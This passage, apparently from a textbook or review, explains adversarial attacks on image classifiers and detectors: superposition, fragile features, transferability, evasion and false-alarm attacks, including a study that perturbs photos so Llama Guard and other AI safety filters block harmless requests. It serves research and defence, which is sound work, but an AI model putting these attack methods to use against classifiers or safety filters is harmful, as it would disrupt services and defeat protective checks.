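Nobody can list all the features in a real network, so the clearest tests use tiny artificial networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 networks to compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when the features are rarely active. They varied how often features were active across the 30 networks and measured how much an attack of fixed relative size increased the reconstruction error.

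Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to attack, except that vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training networks on attacked inputs to make them resistant also reduced their superposition. But these networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter too.

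Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues built a toy classifier for *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026). Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence, so the researchers could recalculate the correct answer after an attack and check that the network's new verdict was wrong. The network passes the evidence through a narrow layer. The table shows how often it was right under attack as the number of classes per dimension increased.

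| Narrow layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it could keep the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. In the compressed networks, the attacks closely matched the best attack calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This match was to be expected, because the attack software was already following the gradient, which is the best attack on a purely linear network. The experiment that removed the compression is better evidence that superposition caused the errors.

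*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connected superposition to fragile features. Elimadi used Gorton and Lewis's set-up but made 30 of the 100 features strong by multiplying their values by 6.0 and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The weak features stood in for fragile ones, a choice that follows the theoretical study *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024), in which robust features are sparse and fragile ones are dense, meaning more widespread. At all four activity levels tested, networks trained on attacked inputs stopped representing the 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones. Networks with ordinary training kept all 100 at two of those levels.

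On this account, training against attacks removes fragile features, so the network has fewer features to store and less superposition. However, the experiment's design made this result likely. The network is penalized for squared reconstruction error, so losing a weak feature adds only 1/900 as much to the penalty as losing a strong one. At the lowest activity level, the attack budget is also about five times the size of an active weak feature. Discarding fragile features may do more harm with real pictures, as the lost accuracy on medical images suggests.

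### Evidence from real networks

In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They compared versions of ResNet18, a common image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. They could not measure superposition directly, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's output from a few active features at a time. The autoencoder made smaller errors on the more robust networks, as expected if they had less superposition. But a robust network's output might also be easier to rebuild because the network discards fine detail, whether or not its features overlap less.

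Gorton and Lewis also counted how many of the autoencoder's features were active. In the last stage of the network, a multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, which is consistent with the attack activating many interfering features at once. A one-step attack raised it only to 128, so not every attack causes a large increase.

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common kind of image network, with a narrow layer just before the final scores. They used the overlaps between the classes' directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For instance, an attack that changed the verdict from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had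 ten, enough for every class to have its own direction. Strong weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, raised the correlation even without a narrow layer.

These results show that interference affects the form an attack takes, but not that less interference makes a real network safer. Under attack with a budget of 2/255, the ten-dimensional networks classified 13.8% of images correctly and the two-dimensional ones 11.5%. Their accuracies before the attack were 89.1% and 57.6%, so the attack flipped about 85% of the initially correct verdicts in the wider networks and 80% in the narrower ones. Stevinson and colleagues cite the uniformly low accuracy under attack as evidence that the vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. It also means that nearly removing interference between classes gave almost no protection, though features in earlier layers may still have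 interfered.

This limitation matters more for a detector with only two verdicts. Such a detector needs only one direction to separate "flag" from "pass", so no other classes can interfere at the final step. If superposition explains its errors, the interference must come from features in earlier layers, which are much harder to identify.

### Where the explanations agree and differ

The three explanations are largely compatible. In the faint-pattern example, the detector relies on a real but fragile pattern, and the attacker erases it with thousands of small changes that add up. A network could also store many such patterns in overlapping directions. Stevinson and colleagues combine the ideas in an account where near-linearity makes attacks possible and interference determines which directions are sensitive.

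Their toy classifier also shows that linearity alone doesn't make a classifier vulnerable. It was linear with and without compression, but attacks succeeded only with compression. The textbook gives a condition for the case where both the classifier and the true rule are linear: adversarial examples exist if an input is further from the true boundary than from the classifier's. A small change can then cross the classifier's boundary without changing the correct answer. Without compression, the toy classifier had learned the true rule almost exactly, so a change that flipped its verdict usually also changed the correct answer.

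The explanations differ most clearly on untrained networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that small changes can flip the output of many deep networks with random weights, because these networks are very close to linear. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a simple gradient step finds such changes with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows. An untrained network has learned no useful patterns, so fragile features can't be necessary for a small change to flip an output. But these proofs don't show why trained networks fail, since training could remove this weakness and introduce another.

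Fragile features explain the relabelling experiment better than linearity alone does. If attacks exploited only accidental sensitivities of one network, another network could learn nothing useful from them. But the experiment doesn't rule out superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack activates a combination of useful features that happen to interfere, and a new network could learn from that combination too.

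To test whether a feature's fragility comes from the data or from superposition, researchers could find the same feature in two networks trained on the same data. If the fragility came entirely from the data, a change to the input of about the same size should erase the feature in both networks. If superposition were responsible, the feature could be sturdy in one network and fragile in the other, depending on which directions it overlapped with. A more direct test would reduce interference throughout a real network without changing anything else, then measure whether attacks needed larger changes to the input. Gorton and Lewis had no method for reducing interference in this way.

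There may also be more than one cause. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose penalty stays low when the weights change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, it cut the share of successful attacks that were bugs from 64% to 28%. But the average change per pixel needed to alter the features shared by the copies stayed at about 0.013 of the brightness range. This suggests that the two weaknesses have different causes.

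Other researchers think the main cause is geometric. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved for an artificial dataset that any classifier's error rate limits how far inputs can be, on average, from the nearest misclassified point. When the data has many dimensions, most inputs can be close to an error even if the error rate is very low. The proof applies only to that dataset, and real pictures may be arranged differently.

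*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measured the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values. Real photographs of a class vary in only about 20 independent ways, but the inputs that an ordinary network confidently calls "cat" vary in about 3,060. Most of these inputs look like noise to a person. A set that extends in nearly every direction is likely to pass close to any picture, so a small change to a photograph of a dog can make the network call it "cat". Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were harder to attack.

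The measurements don't show whether the large sets are a separate cause or a result of fragile features, since a network that responds strongly to faint patterns would confidently label many meaningless inputs. The simplified calculation behind the theory also doesn't fully explain real attacks. It puts the squared distance from a random input to such a set at about 50, but changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3.

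## How one technique can cause both misses and false alarms

A detector misses a target when the target's score falls below the decision threshold, and it raises a false alarm when a non-target's score rises above that threshold. A method that lowers scores can also raise them, so it can cause both errors.

### Reversing the attack

In the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, changing each pixel by 0.02 lowered an AI-generated picture's raw score from +1 to −1. The opposite changes would raise a genuine photograph's score from −1 to +1, so the detector would flag it.

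Many attacks change the input to increase the penalty that training reduces, so the attacker doesn't have to choose whether to raise or lower the score. For an AI-generated picture, the penalty grows as the score falls. For a genuine photograph with score s, the penalty is −ln(1 − s), which grows as the score rises. The same program with the same settings therefore causes misses on AI-generated pictures and false alarms on genuine photographs.

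An attacker can reuse the method for computing changes more widely than any particular pattern of changes it produces. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, changing a pixel by a given amount has the same effect in every picture, so one pattern lowers every score when added and raises every score when subtracted. In a neural network, the gradient differs from picture to picture, so the attacker usually gets the best results by computing a new pattern for each one.

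### Objects that vanish or appear

Object detectors, which locate and name the things in a picture, can also fail in both directions. They propose many boxes, score each for how likely it is to contain an object, and discard those with low scores. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) attacked several detectors using a penalty that grows as the detector's output moves away from a chosen target. The vanishing attack set the target to "no objects" and reduced the penalty. The fabrication attack set the target to the detector's original output and increased the penalty. Most boxes are empty to begin with, so moving away from the original output creates many false objects.

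Both attacks changed each pixel value by at most 0.031 of the brightness range, or about 8/255. The table shows mean average precision on one collection of photographs. This measure runs from 0 to 100% and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

| Detector | No attack | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet53 version | 83.4% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet version | 72.5% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
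| SSD300 | 78.1% | 5.6% | 7.3% |
| SSD512 | 79.8% | 9.9% | 8.3% |

The two attacks produced these similar scores by causing opposite errors. In a photograph of a cyclist, the vanishing attack made SSD300 detect nothing, while the fabrication attack made it report false objects all over the picture with high confidence.

Filters for text are not exempt. In November 2025, researchers reported one technique that caused both errors in two kinds of language-model filter.

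### Unequal margins

One error can still be much easier to cause than the other. In the 10,000-pixel example, the smallest change per pixel that flips a verdict is the gap between the raw score and the threshold, divided by 100. Suppose the threshold is 0, a typical AI-generated picture scores +1, and a typical genuine photograph scores −3. Causing a miss then requires a change of 0.01 per pixel, and causing a false alarm requires 0.03, so an attacker limited to 0.02 can usually cause misses but not false alarms.

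The threshold affects this balance. If the organisers raise it to +0.5 on the raw scale to protect honest entrants, causing a miss takes only 0.005, while causing a false alarm takes 0.035. However, an attacker who only needs some genuine photograph to be flagged can pick one that already scores close to the threshold, which a rival trying to harm a particular entrant cannot do.

The system around a classifier can also make one kind of error more likely than the other. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models that read traffic signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect it,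 while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

If an attack succeeds with probability x at each of m independent moments, it hides a sign only by succeeding at all of them, which has probability x^m. It makes a sign appear by succeeding at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − x)^m. With x = 0.5 and m = 5, these probabilities are about 3% and 97%.

Wang and colleagues applied such formulas to an earlier method that could either hide stop signs or make false ones appear. The hiding version was more successful when measured frame by frame. Once they accounted for memory, the estimated success rate with white-box access was 45.1% for hiding signs and 87.6% for making them appear. The real gap may be smaller, because an attack that fails at one moment probably tends to fail at the next. The estimates also come from research models, and Wang and colleagues tested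 only hiding on the cars themselves.

Only two of their 30 combinations of car, sign and attack hid a sign. They suggest that memory is a major reason so few worked, but it can't be the only one, because both successes were on a car that remembered signs, while all six attacks failed on the car that didn't.

### What the altered input must still do

An attacker who wants a classifier to miss an input has to keep that input useful. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) points out that a disguised intrusion often still has to run as a valid program, and that heavily disguised spam may generate fewer sales. Similarly, a deepfake that no longer resembles its subject is of little use, even if it gets past every detector.

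An attacker who wants a false alarm has to keep the input harmless, because if people would flag it too, the flag is correct. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), an object that a car misreads as a stop sign counts as a success only if people don't see a stop sign and the object looks unremarkable in an everyday setting. In a user study, 21% of people took the paper's own objects for a normal sign. For a competing method's objects, which included the word "STOP", 68% recognised a stop sign, so the cars were arguably right to detect one.

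A cheating entrant can freely alter the picture they submit, while a malicious rival has to alter a photograph that somebody else will submit, without that person noticing.

### Integrity and availability

Security researchers usually classify attacks by the harm they do. An integrity attack gets a system to accept something it should have blocked, while an availability attack keeps the system from serving its legitimate users. Causing misses is the obvious way to carry out an integrity attack, and causing false alarms is the obvious way to carry out an availability attack, but definitions have varied.

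*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) defined an availability attack as one that causes so many misses and false alarms that the system becomes unusable. By 2010, Barreno and colleagues associated availability attacks mainly with false alarms, giving the example of a merchant who wants a network filter to block a competitor's customers as intruders.

False alarms alone can make a system useless. In one experiment, the 2010 group tampered with 1% of a spam filter's training messages. In the worst case, the filter then classified 83% of legitimate messages as spam, while still catching all the real spam.

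That attack relied on access to the training data. Barreno and colleagues found that availability attacks on a finished classifier were uncommon, and suspected that people who only wanted to disrupt a service had easier ways to do it.

The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, regardless of whether they cause a miss or a false alarm. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to a system. An integrity violation makes the system produce the predictions the attacker wants. NIST classes attacks that alter the input to a trained classifier as integrity violations. A deliberate false alarm can fit both definitions, because the attacker gets the prediction they want and a legitimate user loses access.

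An attacker can even break into a system by causing a false positive. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) treats a forced false positive in face recognition as an attack on integrity, because the system is meant to verify identity and a false match could admit an impostor. The paper also describes attacks on integrity and availability as "closely related in goal and method".

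Relatively few false alarms can make a detector much less useful when the class it flags is rare. The photography competition's detector normally flags 125 entries, 80 of them correctly. If an attacker gets another 90 genuine photographs flagged, the reviewers have 215 entries to check and precision falls from 64% to 37%. The reviewers might then stop using the detector, which would let all 100 AI-generated entries through. Barreno and colleagues described this danger for intrusion detectors in 2006, warning that an attacker can cause so many errors that administrators have to switch the system off.

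### Harmless images that trigger safety filters

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that cause false alarms in safety filters, which screen requests before they reach an AI model. In the study's scenario, an attacker slightly alters ordinary photographs and posts them online. Someone else downloads one and uses it in a harmless request, such as asking an image editor to remove the background, and the filter blocks the request. The attacker can't know what that person will write, so the photograph has to trigger the filter whatever text comes with it.

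The researchers attacked four filters with white-box access, using photographs of everyday scenes from two collections and budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. A language model wrote ten realistic requests for each photograph, none of which had been used to prepare the attack. The researchers replaced any request that triggered a filter when paired with the unaltered photograph, so nearly all the remaining flags were due to the alterations.

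The paper's headline success rate of 78% to 84% matches its results for one filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision. Across all four filters, the rate ranged from 70.4% to 85.9%, depending on the filter, the photographs and the budget.

The attack is harder when the attacker doesn't know the text. In one test on Llama Guard with the larger budget, an older method succeeded 96.5% of the time with the texts used to build the attack, but 68.7% of the time with new requests. Shi and colleagues' method fell from 98.9% to 82.8%. They could also make the filter report a chosen category of violation, such as violent crime or sexual content, for about 77% to 81% of the pictures.

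It is less certain that nobody would notice the changes. Shi and colleagues call them imperceptible based on example pictures and an automatic measure of visual difference, which rose from 0.21 to 0.31 when they doubled the budget. A test with human viewers would be better evidence. Ordinary image processing only partly protected against the attack. With the smaller budget, compressing the pictures reduced the attack's success rate on Llama Guard from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing reduced it to 61.4%.

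In this attack, pictures built to trigger one filter triggered another only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute the low rate to differences in the filters' image encoders, the parts that turn a picture into features. Posting such pictures would therefore mainly disrupt services that use the targeted filter.

These results don't show that false alarms are inherently hard to transfer, because the researchers designed the attack around one filter at a time. They even saw low transfer as an advantage for an attacker who runs a competing service with its own filter. The results also don't show whether false alarms are easier to cause than misses, because the researchers did not try to get unsafe pictures past the same filters.

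### Ignoring changes that matter

Training a classifier to keep its verdict after any small change to an input is an obvious defence against both errors, but it can cause mistakes when the change alters the correct answer. For example, a content filter should change its verdict if someone edits a few pixels of a harmless picture to add a banned symbol.

| | Correct answer stays the same | Correct answer changes |
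|---|---|---|
| Verdict stays the same | Correct | Error: the classifier is too insensitive |
| Verdict changes | Error: the classifier is too sensitive | Correct |

The table assumes two classes and a correct verdict before the change. Either kind of error can be a miss or a false alarm. For example, an insensitive filter misses a newly added symbol and keeps flagging a picture after someone removes the symbol.

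In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed that reducing one problem can worsen the other. They call insensitivity "invariance". To study it, they tried to turn one handwritten digit into another by changing each pixel by up to 40% of the brightness range, then asked 40 people to identify the resulting digits. An automated method changed the digit that people saw in 37 of 100 images. One of the researchers edited 50 images by hand and changed the digit in 88% of them.

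The researchers then tested a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the standard test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. On the 100 automatically altered images, the network gave the original answer 96% of the time but agreed with what people now saw only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but its definition of a correct answer was the original label, even after the image had become a different digit.

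An ordinary network did better on such images. Among the automatically altered images that people read as a new digit, it agreed with people on 51%. Five networks designed to resist attack agreed on 8% to 27%, although some were designed for smaller or different kinds of change. In a separate comparison, networks trained to withstand larger changes agreed with people less often. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training helped, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

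Choosing a better limit on the size of the changes doesn't fully solve the problem, because changes of the same size can differ in whether they alter what the image shows. Tramèr and colleagues compare two changes to a photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, while the other adds random noise that is almost invisible. The two are equally large by a standard measure, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A network that keeps the same label after every change of that size will label the pineapple a goldfinch, but a network that doesn't may mislabel the goldfinch when the noise is added.

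A distance measure that always matched meaning would avoid this, but the researchers proved that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a measure, every picture would be closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class, so anyone could classify a new picture perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

Training a network to resist small changes to an image can also make it favour the wrong cues. In the digit collection, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small changes hardly affect that number. Yet Tramèr and colleagues presume that this cue would be little help in recognising handwriting in general. A network trained this way may rely more on such cues because the more meaningful ones are easier to disturb.

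The experiments allowed changes of up to 0.4 of the brightness range, much larger than in most attacks on photographs. A limit of 8/255, for example, is about 0.03 of the range and seldom alters what a photograph shows. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no other image collection had networks that could withstand such large changes. They cite evidence that the problem could extend to photographs as defences improve, including a study in which changes of about 25/255 reliably misled people labelling small pictures.

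Salvatore and colleagues later found (2026) that networks that were harder to attack confidently assigned a smaller range of inputs to each class, which suggests that they ignored fewer differences. This is compatible with Tramèr and colleagues' findings, because a network can reject more meaningless inputs and still miss a meaningful edit to a real image. Salvatore and colleagues considered all possible inputs, most of which look like noise, while Tramèr and colleagues looked only at changes within a fixed distance of a real image.

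The trade-off takes a different form for detectors of AI-generated pictures. The correct answer depends on how a picture was made, so adding a little noise to an AI-generated picture can't make it genuine. But the evidence of its origin can be very faint. In the earlier example of a generator's pattern, AI-generated and genuine pictures differed by an average of only 0.02 per pixel. A detector that ignores every change of that size also ignores the pattern, so without other evidence it can only guess.

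## Why an attack built on one classifier can work on another

The pictures that Shi and colleagues built to trigger one safety filter rarely triggered another, but many other attacks do work on more than one classifier. If an altered picture gets past both a public detector and the competition's detector, the two must have something in common. An extreme case shows that the same attack can work on two detectors even if their internal workings do not match.

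### Different features, same verdicts

Suppose the competition's detector computes the same three features as the public one but stores them, along with their weights, in a different order. For the harbour picture, the public detector's features are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, with weights of 2.0, −3.0 and 1.0. The competition's detector has features of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, with weights of −3.0, 1.0 and 2.0. Both add the same constant, −0.3, so they give every picture the same raw score, 0.8 for this one. Any change to the picture moves both scores by the same amount.

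Suppose the attacker could change the features directly. Adding −0.2, 0.3 and −0.1 to the public detector's list changes each feature in the direction opposite to its weight's sign. This lowers the raw score by 1.4, so the picture passes. Adding the same three numbers to the competition detector's list raises its score by 0.7.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proved a general version of this. Let φ(x) be a network's list of H features for an input x, and let w be its list of weights. The score is w·φ(x), which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. A second network mixes the features with a reversible matrix Q, so that its features are Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw. The mixing cancels out:

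(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x).

The two networks give the same score for every input, altered or not, so a change to the input affects both scores equally. But adding the same change δ directly to each network's features raises the first network's score by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), which is usually a different amount.

If Q is a random rotation or reflection, the fraction of the best feature change's effect on the first network that carries over to the second is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Its average is 0, and its average size, ignoring sign, is about √(2/(πH)). With 512 features, that size is about 3.5%, and the effect is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The chance that at least 20% carries over, in either direction, is less than one in 10,000.

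Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on ten image classifiers with the same architecture, ResNet18. They trained all ten on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy and varied only the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights. They built each attack on between one and seven of the networks by searching for a single change that would make those networks assign 20 images of one class to another chosen class. They then tried each attack on other networks.

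Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the new networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Changes to the output of an inner layer could fool the attacked networks just as reliably, but seldom fooled the new ones. Changes at the first layer sometimes carried over, perhaps because the networks still differed little at that point. The changes were allowed to be larger than the usual 8/255, so the experiment is better evidence for the contrast between the two kinds of attack than for how often barely visible changes transfer. Real networks also differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

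### How much of an attack carries over

Two separately trained detectors never compute exactly the same function, but we can calculate how similar they must be for an attack built on one to work on the other. Let g be the gradient of the target's penalty with respect to the input. A small change δ to the input raises that penalty by about δ·g. The attacker doesn't know g, so they use the surrogate's gradient, ĝ.

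Suppose the budget ε limits the length of the whole change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The best change for the surrogate then has length ε and points along ĝ, so δ = εĝ/‖ĝ‖, where ‖ĝ‖ is the length of ĝ. Substituting this into δ·g gives

rise in the target's penalty ≈ ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with white-box access would follow g itself, and the cosine would be 1. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the move to another model.

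An attack keeps 30% of its effect at a cosine of 0.3, so the attacker must change the input about 3.3 times as much to do the same harm. A cosine of 0.3 is still far higher than chance would produce. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026, either positive or negative.

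The earlier 10,000-pixel detector, whose weights were all 0.01 or −0.01, shows how this affects a verdict. If the surrogate's weights also take only these values, the cosine is the share of pixels where the two detectors' weights have the same sign, minus the share where the signs differ. The target gives an AI-generated picture a raw score of +1, and the attacker changes each pixel by 0.02, using the signs of the surrogate's weights to choose the direction.

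| Pixels where the signs agree | Cosine | Fall in the target's score | Change per pixel needed to flip the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.010 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.020 |
| 65% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.033 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | No size is enough |

A white-box attack on this picture needs only half of the 0.02 budget, so an attack that uses the full budget succeeds even with an imperfect surrogate, as long as the cosine is at least 0.5. The same formula applies to false alarms, because reversing the attack on both detectors leaves the cosine unchanged.

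Demontis, Melis and colleagues derived the formula in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019) and identified three factors that affect transfer. The first is the length of the target's gradient, since a target that reacts strongly to small changes is easier to attack from any surrogate. The second is how closely the two gradients align, measured by the cosine. The third is how much the surrogate's penalties would vary if the attacker retrained it on a different sample of the same kind of data. This matters because an attack can exploit a peculiarity of one training sample that the target probably won't share. The formula leaves out this third factor because it describes only the slope at the starting point.

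They tested these ideas on several kinds of classifier, including small neural networks, that told handwritten 8s from 9s. The surrogates and targets learned from separate sets of 5,900 images. Across pairs of models, the cosine had a correlation of 0.91 with the ratio of the error rate under the transferred attack to the error rate under a white-box attack. Simpler surrogates, which vary less from one training set to another, tended to produce attacks that transferred better, even when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data.

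### Why separate training gives similar gradients

Separately trained detectors can have aligned gradients because the same patterns help all of them tell AI-generated pictures from genuine ones. In the 10,000-pixel example, the two kinds of picture differ by an average of 0.02 at every pixel, and each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.25. Suppose two people each build a detector from their own collection of 100 pictures of each kind. They set the weight at each pixel to 0.01 or −0.01, depending on which kind is brighter there on average in their collection.

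Each person gets the sign right at about 71% of pixels, so their detectors agree on the sign at 59% of pixels, and the cosine between them is 0.18. With 1,000 pictures of each kind, they agree at 93% of pixels and the cosine rises to 0.86. The two people never exchange pictures or weights, but their detectors become similar because both are learning the same difference between the classes. Real networks can use many different combinations of patterns, so their gradients usually align less well.

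An attacker can sometimes exploit this difference without training a surrogate. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues calculated the average image of a handwritten 3 and of a handwritten 7, then shifted each image in the direction from its own digit's average to the other's. Some of the shifted images showed a faint trace of the other digit, but people could still recognise the original digit.

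| Classifier | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic (also uses products of pairs of pixels) | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected neural network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 76% |

All four classifiers lost accuracy, although the shift was computed from the data alone. The convolutional network, a type designed for images, lost the least. A similar shift worked on Android malware detectors. Changing an average of fewer than ten of 1,000 yes-or-no features reduced a linear detector's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%.

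Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment showed that some of these shared patterns are fragile features, since a new network could learn from changes built to fool an old one.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the role of the data more directly with their toy classifier. They trained networks from different random seeds to separate seven classes using only two dimensions, so that directions for different classes overlapped, and varied which kinds of evidence tended to appear together. When the evidence for each class appeared independently, the networks arranged the classes differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence appeared in pairs, 33% transferred. When each class's evidence tended to appear with that of its neighbours in a ring, nearly every network learned the same arrangement up to a rotation, and 98% transferred.

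The leftover rotation didn't matter, because networks whose internal directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attack on the input. Stevinson and colleagues proved this, and it agrees with Gupta and colleagues' result. The experiment shows that patterns in the data can cause transfer, but it tested only a small linear network. In image networks trained on CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes in the final layer were also similar across seeds, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. Those correlations cover only the final layer, so earlier layers could still differ.

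### Many directions can work

An attack built on one classifier can work on another even if it doesn't exactly follow the target's gradient. Suppose a change to the input flips the target's classification whenever its cosine with that gradient is at least α. Tramèr and colleagues proved that up to 1/α² directions at right angles to one another can meet this condition, provided the input has that many dimensions. If α is 0.3, up to 11 directions can.

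One experiment used two fully connected networks that recognised handwritten digits. On average, there were about 44 directions per image in which a change fooled the attacked network, and about 25 of these also fooled the other network. Random combinations of the directions fooled the attacked network 99% of the time and the other one 89% of the time. Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions. About 15 fooled the attacked network, and only two of those also fooled the other.

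Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart different models' decision boundaries were. In a given direction from an image, two models' boundaries were usually closer to each other than either was to the image. So an attack that goes somewhat past the surrogate's boundary is likely to cross the target's as well. Demontis and colleagues therefore built attacks to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer, instead of stopping as soon as its classification changed.

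### One change for many inputs

A universal perturbation is a single change that makes a classifier misclassify most of the inputs it is added to. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced the idea and showed that such changes also fool other networks. The method goes through a collection of images and adjusts the change whenever the classifier still classifies an image correctly, keeping the change within the budget. According to a later survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), about 2,000 images were enough to make a change that fooled ImageNet networks on roughly half of all images.

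With more images, the original method fooled some networks up to 93% of the time. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) reports that a change built on VGG-16 fooled each of five other networks at least 56% of the time. The usual explanation is that the decision boundary has a similar orientation near many images, so a change in the same direction often moves them across it.

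Deep networks therefore seem to behave partly like a single weighted sum, for which one change works on every input. Universal perturbations also give a reason to expect transfer, since a change that works on thousands of images can't depend on the peculiarities of one image. But it could still depend on the peculiarities of the network, so it may not work on other networks.

The high rates for ImageNet networks don't apply directly to detectors. A network with 1,000 classes makes an error whenever an attack moves an image from the correct class to any other. In a detector with two verdicts, an attack that lowers every score can cause only misses.

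### When the cosine is a poor guide

The cosine between classifiers' gradients predicted transfer well for Demontis and colleagues' small classifiers, but the relationship is less clear for larger networks. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were almost at right angles, with cosines close to 0. Yet the networks' decision boundaries lined up well when plotted on a plane through an image, with one network's gradient and a random direction as axes.

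*FlyHack* (2026) found an even clearer mismatch between cosine and transfer. It compared 50 models of a fly's visual system with six convolutional networks. Convolutional networks of the same size had an average cosine of −0.08, but half of the fixed-budget attacks transferred between them. The fly models had a higher average cosine of 0.14, and 61% of fixed-budget attacks transferred between them. When each attack was scaled to the smallest size that worked on its surrogate, transfer was lower between fly models (15%) than between same-size convolutional networks (29%).

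An attack can transfer with only a small positive cosine if the budget is large. For example, if a white-box attack needs only 0.5/255 per value and the budget is 8/255, the attack can lose 15/16 of its effect on the other classifier and still succeed. A large budget can't explain transfer when the cosine is negative. But the formula uses the gradient at the original input, and an attack with many steps can end up far from there. A network's score may have small local fluctuations that determine its gradient at one point, while its overall trend across a larger distance resembles another network's. Some pairs of networks or some inputs may also have much better alignment than the average cosine suggests.

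Measuring the cosine during an attack doesn't fully solve the problem. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) attacked classifiers of radar signals and tracked the gradient alignment between the surrogate and three targets. The alignment rose for roughly the first eight steps, then fell considerably. The attack method with the best-aligned gradients did not have the highest transfer rate.

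How closely two classifiers' gradients align seems to affect whether an attack transfers between them. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) trained networks to keep their gradients at right angles to those of a reference network. Attacks transferred less often as the alignment decreased, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is stronger evidence than a correlation among existing models, though the extra training may also have changed other properties, such as the length of the gradients.

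*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared the internal representations of many convolutional networks. It found a complicated relationship between their similarity and how well attacks transferred, and this relationship varied between subsets of the data. Other researchers have looked at how flat the penalty is around an adversarial example, because a flatter region may be less specific to one model. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended networks, describes the evidence on this as conflicting.

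### Leaving the shape of natural data

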